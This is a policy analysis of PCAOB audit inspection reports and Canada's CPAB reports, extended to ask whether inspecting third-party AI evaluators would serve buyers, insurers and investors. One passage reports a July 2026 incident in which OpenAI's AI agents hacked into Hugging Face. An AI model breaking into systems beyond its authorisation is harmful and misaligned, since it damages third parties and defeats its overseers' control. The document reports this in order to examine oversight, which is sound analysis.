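The PCAOB asked for comments on its 2026–2030 strategy by May 15, 2026, including which inspection information people would find most useful. Mondaq (2026) reports that Botic encouraged suggestions for improving the public reports.

The audit committee group asked for clearer severity ratings and faster inspections that focus more on quality control. Logothetis has also welcomed Goldman's suggestion to require firms to give audit committees the reports every year. "I love it, and we need to find a way to do it", he said, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis addresses the board's credibility problem*. Investors, however, may soon have less of a voice inside the PCAOB. In August, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

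Logothetis, who spent 40 years at EY, wants inspectors to concentrate on firms' quality control and use individual audits mainly to check it. In a June speech quoted in CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*, he said that the "non-statistical sample of audits" does not give a complete view of how a firm's system works. The PCAOB has set up an Inspections Modernization Council of 12 outside members to advise on the change and on making the reports more useful to readers.

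The council discussed proposals from PCAOB staff in July and August. The Board had not approved them when the PCAOB published them later in August. The staff would abolish Parts I.A, I.B and I.C and sort findings by severity:

| Type of finding | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Part I.A | Public, as an "audit failure" or the milder "improvement required" |
| Significant findings not published now | Public |
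| Part I.B, significant | Public |
| Part I.B, less than significant | Dropped |
| Part I.C, found by inspectors and significant | Public |
| Part I.C, found by inspectors but less than significant | Dropped |
| Part I.C, reported by the firm | Dropped |
| Part II | Private for 12 months, then public if the firm has not fixed the problem |

Separating audit failures from audits that only need improvement would give audit committees the clearer severity ratings that some of them want, but it would also make new results hard to compare with old ones. If nine of a firm's 64 inspected audits appeared in Part I.A, its deficiency rate would be 14 percent. If the PCAOB classed three of those nine as only needing improvement, the firm would have six audit failures, and a careless reader might conclude that its deficiency rate had fallen to 9 percent.

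The number of inspected audits would vary more too. Staff suggest inspecting 10 to 25 audits at a large firm with lower risks and 25 to 60 at one with higher risks, plus extra audits chosen for particular risks. If inspectors found no deficiencies in 25 audits, a firm's true deficiency rate could still be as high as 13 percent, compared with 6 percent if they found none in 64. But if inspectors chose more of the audits at random, the results would better represent the firm's other work. Logothetis has said that the PCAOB might inspect more audits overall, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026).

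The greatest risk for readers is that inspectors would put more effort into reviewing quality control, where the law keeps their criticism private for at least 12 months. Under the staff's proposals, the public report would include the firm's own published conclusion about its quality control. A reader could see that a firm considered its system effective and not learn for a year or more that inspectors disagreed.

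The staff are also considering issuing the public and private portions on separate dates, which could make the audit findings public sooner. But if the 12-month period started when a later private report was issued, criticism of quality control would take even longer to reach the public.

The main decision since October concerns the rules for firms. Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* reports that on November 2 the SEC approved amendments to QC 1000, the new quality control standard. Despite its headline, the article describes no decision on what inspection reports will contain. The slides do not propose naming clients.

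### Canada's new reports

Canada's audit regulator, CPAB (2026), published its first reports on individual firms in March 2026. It also requires firms to share findings on a company's audit with that company's audit committee, whereas American firms can choose whether to do so. Canadian audit committees therefore get the information they most need without the regulator naming the company in public. Shareholders gain less because they still depend on the committee to act.

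Readers can compare the two countries' reports for a few firms. Ellis notes that both regulators reported clean results for De Visser Gray, a small Vancouver firm, and good results for Deloitte Canada. The agreement is weak evidence, since the PCAOB inspected only three audits at De Visser Gray and five at Deloitte Canada. A firm with a true deficiency rate of 23 percent would still have a 46 percent chance of no findings in three audits.

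Researchers could test whether the Canadian changes alter what firms and clients do by comparing Canadian companies, before and after the changes, with similar American companies, whose disclosure rules stayed the same. Clients of Canadian firms that the PCAOB does not inspect would be especially useful to study, because the public had no inspection reports on those firms before. If the audit committee rule took effect with the legal changes of March 2025, its effects might appear a year before the first public reports.

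The share of inspected audits with significant findings fell from 34 percent in 2023 to 24 percent in 2024 (CPAB 2026), before the new reports existed. Researchers who compared 2023 with 2026 would wrongly attribute that fall to the reports. The reports cover inspections after March 24, 2025, but many of the inspected audits were probably complete or nearly so by then, so the 2026 inspections are the first fair test of whether publicity improves the work. Because CPAB inspects only about 120 audits a year, the rate would have to fall by about 10 percentage points for researchers to distinguish the change from chance.

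A test of dismissals would take much longer. About 28 of the companies inspected in 2025 had significant findings. Detecting a rise in the dismissal rate from 5 to 10 percent would require about 430 such companies, or about 15 years of inspections at that pace. Researchers could get an answer sooner by asking audit committees whether they questioned the auditor or demanded changes after a finding.

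CPAB could also use its own records to test whether publicity makes auditors more guarded. If it does, they should take longer to answer inspectors' questions and dispute more findings than they did before March 2025.

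## Whether reports on AI evaluators would reach the people who rely on them

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have begun to let outside evaluators examine their models and safety practices. Few of the people who rely on an evaluator's conclusions can check its work, much as few shareholders can check an audit. A body like the PCAOB could inspect the evaluators and publish its findings, but none of the main American measures of 2026 provides for routine inspections.

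Nobody has yet measured how readers respond to reports on AI evaluators, so any forecast has to rely on an analogy with audit firms. The analogy suggests that large buyers of AI, such as government agencies, could use these reports even if they named no developers. Shareholders would probably get less from them, and a developer whose evaluator received a poor report would have few other evaluators to switch to.

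### Who evaluates the developers, and who pays

According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, pledged in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. Embedded evaluators have access like an employee's, so they can observe training and question staff as well as test the finished model.

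Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit, had started receiving this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the four choices but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

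Developers choose their evaluators, as companies choose their audit firms, but the evaluators' funding comes from several sources. Anthropic pays Accenture directly and has run a joint business group with it since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits, which would use their own funds.

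Even a nonprofit evaluator may need the developer's resources. METR investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. The model METR used belonged to the same family as one involved in the attack, so a fault common to that family could have affected the investigation too.

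Most of the people who could use an evaluator's conclusions did not hire the evaluator. Government agencies and businesses decide whether a model is safe enough to use, insurers decide what to charge for covering it, and investors decide what its developer is worth. The public bears some of the risk without making any of these decisions.

### Who checks the evaluators

An evaluator's report on an AI developer corresponds to an audit opinion. The equivalent of a PCAOB inspection report would be a report on the evaluator itself, by someone who had examined the evaluator's evidence. The measures adopted so far mostly concern evaluators' reports on developers.

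| Measure | Force | Who checks the evaluator | Where the results go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' pledges | Voluntary | No outside inspector | METR publishes its assessments of Anthropic; OpenAI has separate agreements |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No outside inspector | A committee of the developer's board |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audits compulsory from 2028 | No outside inspector | The public, with redactions |
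| California SB 813 | Voluntary state designation | State agency, when it designates or suspends | The law leaves this open |
| California AB 1405 | Registration compulsory from 2029 | State agency, after a complaint | The developer |

SB 315, enacted as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each developer must hire an evaluator every year to judge whether it has "substantially complied" with the Act, which includes following its own published safety framework. The developer and evaluator must not have a financial interest in each other, and the evaluator's fee must not depend on the result. The evaluator must also describe any material deviations, its methods and its conflicts of interest.

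The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report. It may redact the copy to protect trade secrets or security, and state officials get a redacted copy too. The Act's audit provisions do not require the evaluator to show the state its work papers.

The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's SB 315 to federal securities law because the state requires disclosures and leaves the public to judge. That approach depends on people reading them. According to *Show Your Work* (2026), by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, New York passed a similar audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation in which the industry had heavy influence.

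California oversees the evaluators more directly. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) allows only registered evaluators to audit the controls that a developer needs to comply with state law. The evaluator must tell the developer about any deficiencies and gaps in the evidence, and keep its documentation for ten years. The state's Government Operations Agency may investigate reported violations and remove the evaluator from the registry. The law requires the agency to publish each evaluator's description of its services and procedures, but not the complaints against it.

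The second California law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), lets the agency designate some evaluators as "independent verification organizations". By January 2028 the agency must write criteria for designation and procedures for suspending it. Grounds to consider include false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest and inadequate documentation. The agency would have to inspect an evaluator's files to find inadequate documentation, but the law sets no schedule for inspections.

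Under SB 813, designated evaluators must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding, but they don't have to report the results of their assessments. The law doesn't require developers to hire a designated evaluator, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary.

The White House accord, which President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026, calls for each company to work with an external auditor or evaluator. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The evaluator reports to an independent committee of the company's board, which must make sure the company fixes any problems. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, and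 the companies are to develop standards together.

### What a PCAOB for AI would add

Supporters of AI auditing often compare it to financial auditing. Citizen Portal's account of a hearing on AB 1405 quotes Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition as saying that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements". He thinks registered evaluators could create the same kind of public confidence in AI.

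AB 1405 only partly resembles the PCAOB system. The PCAOB registers audit firms, sets standards for their work, inspects it and disciplines firms that fall short. California's two laws provide for registration, a search for suitable standards, and removal or suspension, but not for regular inspection, which produces the PCAOB's reports.

In June 2026, Amodei called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties, with a government agency able to block dangerous models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he used the Federal Aviation Administration's checks on aircraft as his example. An agency with that power could act on a finding itself, so it would not need buyers or investors to read the reports.

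The proposals also differ on disclosure. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which draws on auditing in other high-stakes industries, proposes that evaluators test developers' specific safety claims and report publicly on the results. Anthropic argues that some of the underlying information must stay private because it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It wants evaluators to see that information and publish their evidence and reasoning.

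Both positions concern reports on developers. A PCAOB-like body would also have to decide how much to publish about evaluators. If it copied the PCAOB, it would leave out the developers' names and, at first, any criticism of an evaluator's quality control.

The most serious objection is that inspectors would have few standards to judge evaluators against. A PCAOB inspector can call an audit deficient because written standards specify what evidence an auditor needs. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce, speaking about an earlier draft of AB 1405, told the hearing that AI auditing has no objective standards for judging auditors, and that a registry without them "will breed distrust". The enacted bill requires evaluators to follow widely recognized standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so much of her objection stands.

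Without agreed standards, a finding might show only that an inspector and an evaluator prefer different methods. Evaluators could then dismiss findings as differences of opinion with more justification than audit firms have. The working groups that SB 813 sets up may reduce the problem, though they will include engineers from the companies that the evaluators assess.

Evaluators also have small staffs. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who argues that METR's six embedded researchers are too few to audit a frontier developer. His company sells security services, but six people are few for such an audit. Answering an inspector's questions would take time from those six people, and the inspecting body would want to recruit from the same small pool of experts.

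Inspecting AI evaluators could be worthwhile even if nobody read the reports. PCAOB inspections seem to have raised investors' trust apart from the reports, and evaluators might keep better evidence if they expected an inspector to ask for it.

### Whether readers could act on the reports

AI evaluators resemble very small audit firms, which have so few clients that investors can tell whose audit a finding concerns. If an evaluator works for two developers, the label "Developer A" would not conceal the identity of either one very well.

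Identifying the model may be harder than identifying the developer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a developer uses a model internally, before release, and that many depend on the controls around the model. A weakness in an assessment of those controls could affect several models. Developers also replace their models often, so if a report took as long as the PCAOB's latest ones, the model it concerned might no longer be on sale.

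AI developers would find it harder to switch evaluators than clients of small audit firms find it to switch auditors, because those clients have many similar firms to choose from. OpenAI and Anthropic have named six evaluators between them, and METR works for both. If METR received a bad report, each developer would have to find a replacement with similar expertise, and some candidates would have commercial ties to the developer. Accounting firms may add to the options, because AB 1405 lets them meet several of its requirements by following their own professional standards.

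More choice of evaluators would not always help, because a developer could use it to find a more lenient one. This would be easier to spot if a report on an evaluator listed the developers that had recently stopped using it.

Whoever appoints the evaluator is best placed to act on a report about it. In a listed company, the audit committee appoints the auditor. The White House accord gives each developer a similar committee. Business Standard reports that this committee oversees controls and receives reports, but does not mention a power to hire or dismiss the evaluator. Without that power, the committee could still have to persuade management to act on a damning report.

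There is also not always a share price that could fall in response to a report. Most evaluators are nonprofits, which have no shares, and privately owned developers have no daily share price. Alphabet and Meta have publicly traded shares, but AI models are only part of their business. Insurance, procurement contracts and private funding rounds also involve prices, but researchers would find them harder to observe.

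The reports would be easier to use if they included an overall judgement of the evaluator, like the ratings in peer review. SB 813 comes closest to this, because an evaluator either has the state's designation or lacks it. But if nearly every applicant gets and keeps the designation, buyers will learn little from it about which evaluator is better. The verdict in an Illinois audit is about the developer, not the quality of the evaluator's work.

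### An example: three deficient assessments out of ten

Suppose an inspecting body reviews all ten assessments that an evaluator completed in a year and reports that three lacked enough evidence for their conclusions. The report names no developers or models. A government agency is about to buy a model that the evaluator approved in one of those ten assessments.

The report does not show that any of the models is dangerous. To see what it does tell the agency, assume that one model in ten has a dangerous fault. A sound assessment catches 80 percent of such faults and never rejects a safe model, while a deficient one approves everything. If the agency had believed all ten assessments were sound, it would have put the chance of a fault in an approved model at

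(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 2.2 percent

After the report, it has to allow for a three in ten chance that the assessment was deficient:

(0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10) / (0.7 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 1) = 4.7 percent

The estimated risk has more than doubled, although the agency still doesn't know which assessments were deficient. A second assessment costs $500,000 and would catch 80 percent of the remaining faults. If a fault would cost the agency $20 million, the second assessment would prevent average losses of about $350,000 based on the estimate before the report and $750,000 based on the estimate after it, so the report makes it worth buying. It would prevent less if the second evaluator used the same methods as the first and missed the same faults.

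An easier option is for the agency to ask the developer whether its assessment was one of the three, and refuse to sign until it gets an answer. If the answer is yes, the chance of a fault is 10 percent, and if no, it is back to 2.2 percent. The developer would need to know the answer, so the inspecting body would have to let evaluators tell their clients, as the PCAOB lets auditors do. A small business buying the same model doesn't have the bargaining power to demand an answer.

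An investor is in a weaker position. Suppose a listed developer's model was among the ten, and its shares would fall 5 percent if investors learned that the assessment was deficient. If the report gives no names, the expected loss is 5 percent × 3/10, or 1.5 percent, about 220 times the equivalent figure for a client of Deloitte. But 5 percent is probably far too high for missing evidence about one product of a large company. If the right figure is 0.5 percent, the expected loss is 0.15 percent, too small to distinguish from the share's ordinary daily movement. An investor who already expected three deficient assessments in ten would have no reason to sell.

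Investors negotiating to put money into a private developer could ask for a lower price, as buyers of new shares in a listed company could, or for the missing evidence. An insurer covering the agency's $20 million loss could raise its premium by about $500,000 to match the 2.5-percentage-point rise in risk.

All of this assumes that the inspectors reviewed every assessment. If they had picked ten at random from a much larger number, the evaluator's true deficiency rate could be from about 11 to 60 percent. The agency would still have reason to ask questions, but it could not use the report to rank this evaluator against another with one or two deficient assessments.

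### Where AI evaluation differs from auditing

Some differences between auditing and AI evaluation make published reports more valuable for AI. Government buyers and insurers don't hire the evaluator the way audit committees hire the auditor, so they are less likely to have heard of a finding before publication. They can also respond without replacing the evaluator, by choosing another developer's model or limiting what they use the model for.

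Errors in AI evaluations may also stay hidden longer than errors in audits. A restatement sometimes reveals a faulty audit, but a faulty AI assessment may go unnoticed until there is an accident or an attack. Inspecting evaluators' evidence is therefore more useful, because waiting for outcomes is a worse way to judge evaluators than to judge auditors.

On the other hand, publishing inspection findings could help attackers, a risk that rarely arises in auditing. For example, an attacker might try a model after reading that an evaluator had barely tested whether it helps people make biological weapons. Inspectors could delay publishing such a finding until the developer had repeated the test, but buyers would keep relying on the old test in the meantime.

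Evaluators may also depend more than auditors on what employees tell them. OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to CNBC. OpenAI disputes this account. If employees hold back, an evaluator could complete every planned test, pass an inspection of its files and still miss what the staff knew.

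The Illinois Act concerns incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The largest difference from auditing is that many of the victims of such an incident would be neither customers nor shareholders of the developer. A share price reflects only the losses that shareholders expect to bear, so if the developer's share price did not move after a critical report on an AI evaluator, that would be poor evidence that the reported problem was harmless.
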